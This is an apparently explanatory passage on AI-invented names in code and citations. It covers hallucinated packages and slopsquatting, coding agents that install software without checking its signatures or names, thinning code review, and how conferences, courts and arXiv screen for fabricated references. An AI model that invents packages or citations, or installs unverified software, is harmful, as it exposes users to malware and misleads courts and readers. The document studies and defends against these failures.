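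## Invented names in code, where software does part of the checking

Code gets some automatic checking because a computer can't run a function that doesn't exist, whereas a judge can rule on a brief without opening any of the cases it cites. This makes code a good place to test whether automatic checking would solve the problem of fabricated items. It solves part of the problem, and how much depends on what the model invented.

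### Four inventions and when they come to light

Suppose a chatbot writes a small web service for a programmer, and the code calls an invented function. In a compiled language such as Java or Rust, a compiler has to translate the code before it can run. The compiler looks up every function by name and stops with an error if one has no definition. The programmer doesn't need to suspect a mistake and can't skip the check, because the code can't run until it compiles.

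Python looks up a function only when the program reaches a line that calls it. If the model invents a function called `read_spreadsheet_fast`, the error usually appears the first time the programmer tries the code. But if the call is in code that handles a rare event, such as a full disk, the program may not crash until months later. Tests catch the error only if they run that line. If a company's tests run 80% of its code, they have a one in five chance of missing an invented function on a random line.

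An invented configuration setting may never cause an error. Many programs read their settings from a text file and ignore any they don't recognise. Suppose a model writes `max_login_attempts: 5` for a server that uses a different name for this setting. The server starts normally and applies its default, which may be no limit. Anyone who later reads the file will think the limit is in place.

Installing a package with an invented name usually fails because the installer can't find the name in the registry. But anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and if somebody has already published one under that name, the installation succeeds.

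### When the invented name is taken

When a package exists under the invented name, a programmer who looks it up finds a real page on the registry and may trust the package more than someone who never looked. But the model generated only a plausible name, not a reference to that package. The package might be a legitimate project on another subject, an empty placeholder or malicious software. Security researchers call the malicious case *slopsquatting*. Installing a package can run its code, so the programmer may discover the mistake only after the code has run.

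The programmer needs to find out who publishes the package and whether it is the one that the documentation describes. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, tried to automate some of this. They gave six models prompts that named obscure or made-up libraries. Two of the names belonged to packages that had appeared on PyPI only after the models' training data ended, so both passed a registry lookup. A second check, based on each package's age and whether it listed an author, marked both for review with a confidence of only 30%. Both may well be legitimate new projects, and the study doesn't claim otherwise.

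### How often models invent package names

In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues published the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They tested 16 models and found that 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist, according to *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The models invented 205,474 different names. Invented packages averaged 5.2% of recommendations for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. These figures are out of date, since the models are from 2023 and 2024.

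Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models that were current in April 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The paper's first version, from May, reported that 4.6% to 6.1% of package mentions were invented. In November Churilov checked the names against the live registries and lowered the range to 3.6% to 5.0%. The best model of 2024 had already scored 3.6%, so the best commercial models had barely improved. DeepSeek's open model did much better than its predecessors, at 4.8%.

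The correction resembles İlter's but is much smaller. Python programmers install some packages under one name and import them under another, such as Pillow, which they import with `import PIL`. The first version counted many such imports as invented names. Churilov removed 296 mentions for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 189 of them were correct imports of this kind.

The rate also depends strongly on what people ask for. In Churilov's data, prompts written by a language model led to about twice as many invented names as real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow did. Hillah and colleagues found none in 1,134 answers to realistic programming tasks, most of which call for well-known libraries. But when the prompts named obscure or made-up libraries, 244 of 600 answers (41%) imported a package that did not exist. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the prompts probably explain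 most of the difference. A programmer doing routine work may go months without seeing an invented package and have little reason to suspect one when it appears.

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names. These make up 5% of the distinct names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. More than half of them are one character away from the name of a real package. A programmer who asks a second model about one of these names may therefore get the same wrong answer, although the models did not necessarily invent the name in response to the same prompt. The repetition also helps defenders, because a registry can block a short list of names. PyPI's rules already prevented outsiders from registering more than half of the Python names on Churilov's earlier list.

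### How many invented names are already taken

Churilov found that within about six months, someone had registered packages under 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%). At least one contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some to keep attackers from using the names. The list of names that all the models invented was accidentally public during those months. This did not noticeably increase registrations, but the study could have detected only a rise to about 10% or more.

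If 4% of the names in a draft are invented and 1.1% of those are already registered, about one in 2,200 of the names that pass a registry lookup is an invention. The lookup is still well worth making because it catches nearly 99% of the inventions. But the estimate assumes that every invented name is equally likely to be registered, while an attacker would prefer the common ones. It also leaves out names that were registered before the test. The models suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware.

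In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) report a much higher share in an August study of models that people can run on their own computers. Their software flagged 179 package names (counting repeats) in the models' code as hallucinated, and half of these were already on PyPI. They conclude that a simple lookup would miss half of the problem.

The flags on registered names don't show that half of all invented names are taken, and Churilov's 1.1% is better evidence, at least for large models. The software flagged these names because of their form and sparse registry records, and Raj and Sahu had not checked whether each was a lookalike or a legitimate project. One of them, `taskgraph`, belongs to Mozilla. At least 54 of the 90 flags are for names that programmers correctly use to import well-known packages, such as `skimage` for scikit-image. Another of these names, `pil`, accounts for 36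 of the flags, and `import PIL` is the normal way to load Pillow. Installing a package under one of those names could still fetch the wrong thing, so some of the flags are useful.

When the first model in Raj and Sahu's system, a small Llama model from Meta, failed on a prompt, the system also passed the prompt to a larger Llama model. The larger model failed on 71 of these 85 prompts, often inventing the same names. A model from another company might have done better, but Raj and Sahu did not test one.

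### What people and agents check before installing

Nobody seems to have measured how often programmers look up a package before they install it. The nearest evidence is in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), where 14 of 20 interviewed developers described testing the code that AI had written for them. One had built a project with unfamiliar technology and could check what the program did but not the code behind it. Such testing would expose most invented functions, but it could easily miss a package that works as expected and also does something else.

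There is better evidence on coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands, and often install software themselves. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked agents to install six real research programs in 1,920 trials. In most trials, the program came with some evidence of its origin, such as a digital signature or a signed record of how it was built. Some of the signatures came from the wrong person. The agents opened this evidence in only nine trials before deciding whether to install, and they never ran a command to verify it, so they were in no position to notice a wrong signature.

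All nine cases came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5. A more capable model, Claude Fable 5, cost about ten times as much per trial and opened nothing in 50 trials. Making the agent ask for approval before each command did not help, but a script approved every request, so the experiment didn't test what a careful person would have done.

Shan's experiment tested whether agents check where software comes from, not whether they check package names. The agents worked offline from a copy of the right program, so they had no invented name to catch. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) examined name checking in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They found that agents usually noticed obvious misspellings, but none of the four agent programs they tested looked names up automatically. A fixed check before installation closed most of the gap.

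The results are similar to those from people reading chatbot answers, who opened few of the sources. An agent doesn't get tired or bored and can look up a name with almost no effort, but it still doesn't do so unless the name looks odd or its instructions require it. A company that wants every name checked should build the lookup into the program that runs the agent, so that the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

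### What human review adds

Most companies ask a colleague to read a change before it is added to the main code. A reviewer could notice an unfamiliar package or a setting that isn't in the manual. But AI has greatly increased the amount of code to review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month between early 2025 and April 2026. The number of reviewers grew more slowly, so each had about twice as many changes to read.

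| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Together, these figures mean that the number of changes per developer that no colleague had reviewed rose from about two a month to about 14. The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise, but this does not by itself show that the missing human reviews would have been a waste of time.

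The revert rate is weak evidence for that. Developers revert a change when someone notices a problem and traces it back to that change. A server that ignores an invented login limit causes no visible problem until someone tries thousands of passwords. Developers may also repair a bad change with a new one instead of undoing it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold, though He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Reverts per developer also rose about 1.4-fold, because their share stayed flat while the total grew.

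The study makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, even with much less human review. That fits expectations for invented functions, which compilers and tests mostly catch before a reviewer sees them. But He and colleagues did not count invented names, so the flat revert rate can't show whether reviewers had been catching them.

Review has thinned at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period studied, humans reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. Reviewers are also commenting less on all changes. By June 2026 they were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on changes in early 2024, and 46% as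 many on other changes.

Reviewers could use their limited time better by concentrating on errors that software can't catch. Looking for misspelled function names in a compiled language wastes their attention, because the compiler catches those. Checking who publishes a new package takes a minute or two, and few changes add one.

### Restricting the names while the model writes

*PackMonitor*, a tool from Tsinghua University, prevents a language model from writing a package name that isn't on a list. It acts only after the model begins an installation command. The model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and PackMonitor checks each possible next token against a list of 706,618 names from PyPI, blocking any that could not lead to a name on the list. The model can end the name only when it matches one on the list.

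If the model gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*), and *A* is the set of tokens still allowed, the new probability of an allowed token is

*p*(*v*) / (the sum of *p*(*u*) over all *u* in *A*),

and the probability of every other token is zero. Liu and colleagues (not the team that studied legal citations) tested the tool on five small open models. Before, between 3% and 8% of the packages these models recommended did not exist. With PackMonitor the figure was zero for every model, and answers took 7% to 28% longer. Asking a model to check its own answer did much less. For the worst of the five, it reduced the rate only from 8.4% to 7.6%.

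The zero follows from the design, since the test counts a package as invented only if it is missing from the list. The study did not measure whether the listed package is the right one, which is what matters to the programmer. One of its examples suggests how a model could choose the wrong one. The package for Google's Protocol Buffers is `protobuf`, but a model may try to install `google-protobuf`, which isn't on the list. Suppose the model has already written "google-" and gives the next token "protobuf" a probability of 98% and "auth" 1%, with the last 1% spread over other allowed tokens. If PackMonitor blocks "protobuf", the probability of "auth" rises to 50%. The model may then recommend `google-auth`, a real package for something else, because it can't go back and delete "google-".

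With PackMonitor, the mistake may take longer to find, because the installation succeeds instead of failing and prompting the programmer to look for the right name. This may be rare, since when a model has learned the subject, the right name is often its second most likely output.

The tool also can't block an invented name once somebody has published a package under it, because the name will be on the next version of the list. A company can avoid this by using its own list of approved packages, which *PackMonitor* allows. Checking that a package is approved is more useful than checking that it exists. The version in the study works only on Python installation commands in a chat, not on the files where projects usually list their packages. It also needs access to the model's probabilities, so users of most commercial chatbots would have to wait for the vendor to add it.

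### Compilers, courts and journals

An unavoidable check like the compiler's can catch errors that no one suspects. Five programmers could all approve a change without reading it, as five lawyers signed the briefs in the *Lexos* case, and an invented Java function would still never reach a customer. But the compiler tests only whether the function exists and accepts the data the program passes to it, so it will accept a function that sorts a list in the wrong order. Similarly, a court that automatically checked whether cited cases exist would have rejected the invented *Varghese* case but accepted the brief in *Farris*, which cited a real case for the opposite of what that case decided.

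An existence check is stronger evidence in a court database than in a package registry. Anyone can register an invented package name on PyPI, but only a court can issue a decision, so nobody can make an invented case real in the same way. Scholarly references fall somewhere in between, because anyone can post a paper on some websites, and even an invented paper can get a record in Google Scholar.

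In another way, code is much easier to check than citations. A compiler has the complete list of functions a program can use, and PyPI's own index defines which packages are on PyPI, so a missing name is almost always an error. A compiler can therefore reject every function it can't find. A court or journal that did the same with citations would also reject a lot of honest work, because court databases and scholarly indexes have gaps.

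## Automatic checks, certificates and bans

A court or a conference has no complete list of real sources, but it can check every submission with software and have a person look up whatever the software can't find. Some leading AI conferences did this in 2026. Courts have mostly relied on signatures instead, and arXiv relies on a ban.

These remedies address different causes of the problem. A free lookup makes checking easier, and a flag beside a particular citation gives the submitter a reason to suspect it. A ban gives careless authors more to lose. A *gate check* is one that every submission must pass before acceptance, so the submitter no longer decides whether to check.

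| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Who does the extra work | Measured effect on fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate check at a conference | Who must check | Senior committee members | Over 100 papers removed at one conference; effect on later papers unknown |
| Screening of court filings | Cost, suspicion and who must check | Clerks or filers | None yet, only tests on planted errors |
| Certificate | Penalty, and suspicion if the signer reads it | Signer | None |
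| Ban | Penalty | Moderators | None |
| Copy of each case with the passage marked | Cost of checking for the signer | Whoever drafts | None |
| Reference tool that inserts only retrieved records | What the model can write | Toolmaker | None for references |

### The ACL 2026 check

In 2026 ACL's organisers ran software on the references in the final, camera-ready copies of accepted papers, and senior committee members reviewed everything it flagged. According to ACL's statement, they confirmed that more than 100 papers cited works that did not exist. They rejected all of those papers, regardless of whether a chatbot or a person had invented the references. ACL's executive later decided that the papers had to go through the normal resubmission process, so authors could correct the references and resubmit but could not keep their place.

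The organisers ran the software only after review, because papers are anonymous while reviewers read them. ACL Rolling Review, which organises the reviewing, gives each paper at least three reviews, so at least 300 reviews had gone into papers that ACL then removed. Reviewers had already spotted many non-existent references themselves, and ACL had rejected the papers containing them too.

Sakai and colleagues report that ACL's main conference and its companion volume, Findings, had 3,086 papers in 2025. If the 2026 conference was about the same size, at least 3% of its accepted papers contained a fabricated reference. For 2025, Sakai's team found such references in 2.6% of papers across the field's three big conferences. The methods differ, but I see no sign in these figures that authors had become more careful.

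The check clearly reduced the number of fabricated references in the published volumes. Nobody knows how many it missed, since ACL did not name the software or publish its error rate. It is also unclear whether authors have checked their references more since then, but repeating Sakai's audit on the papers from 2026 and 2027 could show this.

EMNLP moved the check to the start of the process. GPTZero, which supplies the software, says it will screen every reference in every submitted paper and that senior committee members will examine those it flags. EMNLP may reject a paper for a single reference that nobody can verify. According to EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers*, such a rejection can make all of the paper's authors ineligible for the conference, and GPTZero says the ban covers 2026 and 2027.

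GPTZero's earlier scan of 300 ICLR submissions suggests how much work this creates. The software flagged 90 papers, and people confirmed a fabrication in 50 of them. If EMNLP received 5,000 submissions with the same rates, the committee would have to check 1,500 papers, of which about 670 would be clean. At half an hour each, that would take 750 hours, or five hours for each of 150 senior members. The work is manageable because fabrications are common in such submissions. In İlter's sample, where one reference in 700 was fake, a much smaller share of the flags would have been right.

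NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, was less decisive. An outside analysis had found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted for its 2025 meeting. According to the sarcastically titled blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), the board replied that it was "actively monitoring developments" and seemed unsure what to do about the papers. The post raises the questions of whether a conference should retract such papers or let the authors correct them, and what can be inferred about the rest of a paper from one fake reference.

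For new submissions with fake references, rejection is a better rule than correction, as long as authors know about it beforehand. An author can delete a fake reference in a minute, and the experiments may be sound, but if correction is the only consequence, an author loses nothing by skipping the check and waiting for the conference to do it. ACL could have given authors clearer notice. Its statement relies on the general *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), whose definition of fabrication covers invented data and results. For literature searches with AI, it only applies the usual requirements for accurate citation. ICLR is more explicit and treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics.

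### Screening court filings

Liu and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who tested GPT-5 on legal citations, propose a similar check for courts, with documents screened automatically at or before filing. The software would search legal databases and the web for each citation, open the opinion where it can find one, compare it with the filing, and give clerks a list of possible problems. A partial precedent is Los Angeles County's work with Stanford on AI tools that look for defects in requests for default judgments.

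In the team's tests on excerpts from briefs with planted errors, GPT-5 with search tools caught every non-existent case and 97.1% of the citations whose name and number belonged to different cases. These are the two errors most important for a gate check to catch. The model was much worse at checking page numbers, which free copies of opinions often omit.

In briefs written before chatbots, GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that the researchers had not planted. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter* instead of volume 276. A court would want to know about that error, but automatically refusing the brief would have punished a lawyer for one wrong digit.

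The proposal depends on opinions that free databases often lack, so Liu and colleagues want courts to give free access to all published opinions in their official form. Free access for people is not quite enough, because a free database can still bar automated agents, as CanLII does in Canada.

Liu and colleagues do not say who would pay for this. The software is the smaller expense, and a court could recover its cost through filing fees. Access to the missing opinions could cost much more, because publishers now charge for it. The other big expense is the time spent checking false positives.

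Suppose a court receives 10,000 briefs a year with 20 citations each, and the database lacks 5% of the real cases. The software will flag about 10,000 real citations. If 100 of the briefs contain one fabricated case each, only about one flag in 100 will identify a fabricated case. A clerk who spends five minutes on each flag will need more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

The court could instead send the flags back to the filer, who would get one per brief on average and could clear it by attaching a copy of the case. A filer who has read the case should have a copy at hand, but won't find one if a chatbot invented the case. The flag therefore also serves as a targeted warning, letting the filer withdraw the citation before an opponent or a judge spends time on it. No court seems to have measured whether such screening reduces fabrications.

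### Certificates in Florida and New York

Under a rule change that took effect on June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida also represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The change, set out in the Florida Supreme Court's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), covers both lawyers and people without lawyers. If a court finds the representation untrue, it can impose penalties from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond.

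The signer vouches for the filing's general merits only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause about authorities has no such limit. A careful lawyer who misses a fake case therefore still makes a false representation, though the judge need not punish it. The clause is less clear on whether a real case with the right name and number counts as "accurately cited" if it does not support the lawyer's point.

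The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules, effective June 1. The new part permits AI in drafting, says that filers should not have to disclose it, and offers a model rule that each court may adopt. The model rule warns that AI can invent citations and says that anyone who uses AI must review the document carefully. By signing, they certify that they have done so and that the document contains no fabricated material.

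In November 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also began to require human review of all filings that use AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). A committee that advises Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is considering a verification requirement (Altoona Mirror, 2026, *State may require court filers to verify AI citations*).

Florida's rule has one practical advantage over those in New York and the Tenth Circuit, because it applies whether or not the filer used AI. The Mississippi lawyer who told a judge that her firm used legal research software and not generative AI might have thought New York's model rule did not apply to her. Florida's court also barred local judges from demanding separate disclosures of AI use, which had led to differing requirements.

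Williams, who works for New York's courts, argues that courts are using procedure as a substitute for evidence and that a certificate shows only that a review took place. The quality of that review depends on how often the tool fails and how easily a reader can spot the failures, and nobody has measured either for legal work. One firm had a written policy that its lawyers must verify AI output independently, but a lawyer there still filed hallucinated material in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*.

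The objection is strong against any rule that asks only for a human review. Howe spent six hours on the draft in *Farris* without opening the case he misdescribed. The objection is weaker against the texts in Florida and New York, because both also make the signer vouch for the result. The missing evidence hardly matters for checking whether cited cases exist, since a lawyer can look up 20 cases without knowing a chatbot's error rate. Williams agrees that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate tools.

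Lawyers had mostly lost the excuse of ignorance before certificates were required, which weakens one possible defense of certificates, that they at least remove that excuse. As Calvert notes, the Fifth Circuit held in *Fletcher* that lawyers could no longer plead ignorance after years of news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) thinks the duty to cite real cases should go without saying and that Florida's decision to write it down "borders on absurd".

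The reply is stronger for people without lawyers, who may never have heard that chatbots invent cases. But a certificate warns them only if they read it. In Florida, filing a document automatically makes the representation, so someone who hasn't read the rules will make it without knowing. A checkbox on the filing page, beside a sentence about chatbots and a link to a free database, would probably help them more than the rule itself.

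Nobody has measured whether certificates reduce fabrications. The worldwide count of cases fell in the months after both rules took effect, but it was already falling before then. Florida would be a good place to measure the effect because its rule began across the whole state on one day. A researcher could compare random samples of briefs from before and after that date.

The Alabama Supreme Court used signatures differently in *Ibach v. Stewart*, a trust dispute, by barring one side's lawyer from filing anything else in that court unless another lawyer signs it too. It dismissed the appeal as frivolous in April 2026 after he filed briefs full of fabricated citations, according to the Alabama Workers' Comp Blawg. Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026) adds that he had to pay $17,200 towards the other side's fees and double the costs of the appeal.

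Five signatures did not help in the *Lexos* case, where each lawyer assumed that somebody else had checked. But a co-signer for the lawyer in *Ibach* knows why the court wants a second signature and will be suspicious of every citation. Requiring a co-signer is therefore a sensible remedy for a lawyer with a bad record. If the rule applied to all lawyers, signers would probably assume that somebody else had checked, as they did in *Lexos*.

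### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if their paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked AI output, such as a hallucinated reference or a leftover chatbot remark. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them, 404 Media reported. A section chair has to confirm each decision, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

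The librarian Aaron Tay notes that Dietterich set out the penalty in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, though he also explained it to *Nature*. By July the terms sounded milder. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the peer-review requirement would apply "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically end after three papers. He described the policy as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

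arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. It usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. For a physics collaboration with thousands of members, it would instead ask the collaboration to identify and discipline whoever posted the paper.

Joint responsibility gives senior researchers a strong reason to care about their co-authors' references. At the rate Xu's team found for 2025, someone who co-writes 20 papers a year has a 28% chance of an invalid citation in at least one of them. Not every invalid citation would meet arXiv's standard, but the risk is large enough to justify asking one named person to check every reference list. Otherwise, each co-author may still leave the checking to the others.

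The main weakness is enforcement. The title of a Times Higher Education article, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, sums up the reaction of research-integrity experts. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimated that arXiv papers gained 3,353 fabricated references in August 2025. Even if each affected paper had three, section chairs would have to rule on more than 1,100 papers a month, before any appeals. The "incontrovertible" standard is also hard to meet when a reference can't be found, since half of the citations that Xu's software could not match turned out to be valid. The 16 papers that copied the wrong AugMix title would probably escape the ban, because the AugMix paper exists.

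The author in the earlier example sees an even chance that a reference list contains a fake, and checking the list would cost $50. If arXiv catches one in 100 papers with fake references, checking pays only if the ban would cost the author more than $10,000. The ban might cost a physicist that much, because much of physics relies on arXiv to circulate new work. The loss would be small for an author in a field that rarely uses arXiv.

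arXiv has not said how many authors it has suspended, and nobody has measured fewer fabrications since May. The method of *LLM hallucinations in the wild* could show a change, especially in comparison with an archive that has no such ban. Any result might not last. Sigurðsson says that detection tools have a "short useful lifetime", because AI systems change and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

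### Marked copies and retrieved records

Law firms and authors can also change how they work before they submit anything to a court or a moderator. The Texas lawyer, for example, now requires a marked printout of every cited case. Courts can ask for something similar in the brief itself. Alabama's appeal rules, published by the Alabama Judicial System, already require briefs to cite the specific page that relates to each point.

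The copy has to come from a court or a legal database, unlike the ChatGPT excerpts that LoDuca filed in *Mata*. A printout with a link to its source prevents such filings unless someone deliberately forges the printout.

Marked copies are practical for a brief with 20 cases but less so for a paper with 100 references, many of them books. Authors could instead use a reference tool that inserts only records it has retrieved from a database, so the chatbot never writes a title or DOI itself. This is the same idea as PackMonitor's list of package names, and it has the same limits. The tool may insert a real paper that is not the one the author needs. It can also pass on bad records, such as the wrong AugMix title, though publishers' own records are a safer source.

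No one seems to have run a trial of such a reference tool, and no firm has published its error rates from before and after it began requiring marked copies.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A gate check that looks only for nonexistent sources will pass a real case cited for something it does not say. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), which advises lawyers on how to avoid AI errors, opens with *Mata* and says the brief cited more than a dozen nonexistent cases from ChatGPT, though Judge Castel counted six. The citation would pass both an existence check and an identity check, because *Mata* is a real case and the guide gives the correct volume and page.

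A gate could even increase such errors. A lawyer whose software flags an invented case may ask the chatbot for another, and the chatbot may offer a real case that is only loosely related to the point. The brief will then pass the check, and the opponent will have to read the case to find the problem. Readers may also take a clean result to mean that someone has checked the whole citation, as one chatbot user in Warren's interviews did with a confidence label.

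This is a good reason to label the result narrowly, with words such as "this case exists", but not to skip the check. Existence checks take seconds and leave judges and reviewers more time to examine what the sources say. Software can help with that too, but GPT-5 raised so many false alarms in the Princeton test that a person would still have to read the opinion. Marked copies are a more direct solution because the signer can see whether the passage supports the point.

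### People without lawyers and sources without records

Strict rules could do the most harm to people who represent themselves, many of whom can't afford Westlaw. Low-income Americans get too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a figure Williams cites, so a chatbot may be the only help available.

Some people who file without a lawyer will use a free chatbot. Liu and colleagues tested eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT on about 100 legal drafting tasks, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a filing with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one fake. Florida holds the person who signs that filing to the same standard as a lawyer who has a paid database and a paralegal.

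Holding people without lawyers to a lower standard would be unfair to their opponents, who may also have no lawyer and would have to answer an invented case. It is better to make citations easier to check. Liu and colleagues want courts to explain the risk in their guides for people without lawyers, state the possible penalties and offer simple tools for looking up cases. They note that a New Jersey guide from December 2024 did not mention AI. A screening tool that flags suspect citations before filing would help this group most, because they could remove a fake case without a penalty. Courts should also avoid scaring them away from AI altogether, since it can turn an incoherent complaint into one a judge can follow.

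Researchers who cite old books, theses or work in less widely indexed languages face a similar risk. On average, even large indexes have no match for about one reference in a list of 50. The gaps are probably concentrated in certain fields, so a historian might have ten references flagged and a computer scientist none.

Badalova and Mayr recommend that someone check every flag by hand, as ACL did. But ACL rejected papers after its experts had confirmed that references in them did not exist, while GPTZero says that EMNLP may reject a paper for any "unverifiable" reference. Under EMNLP's wording, a paper could be rejected because a committee member stopped looking too soon for a real thesis. ACL described no step that let authors answer a flag before rejection, and EMNLP should add one. An author who has used an obscure thesis can usually send a photograph of its title page within a day, which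 is much faster than having a committee member search library catalogues.
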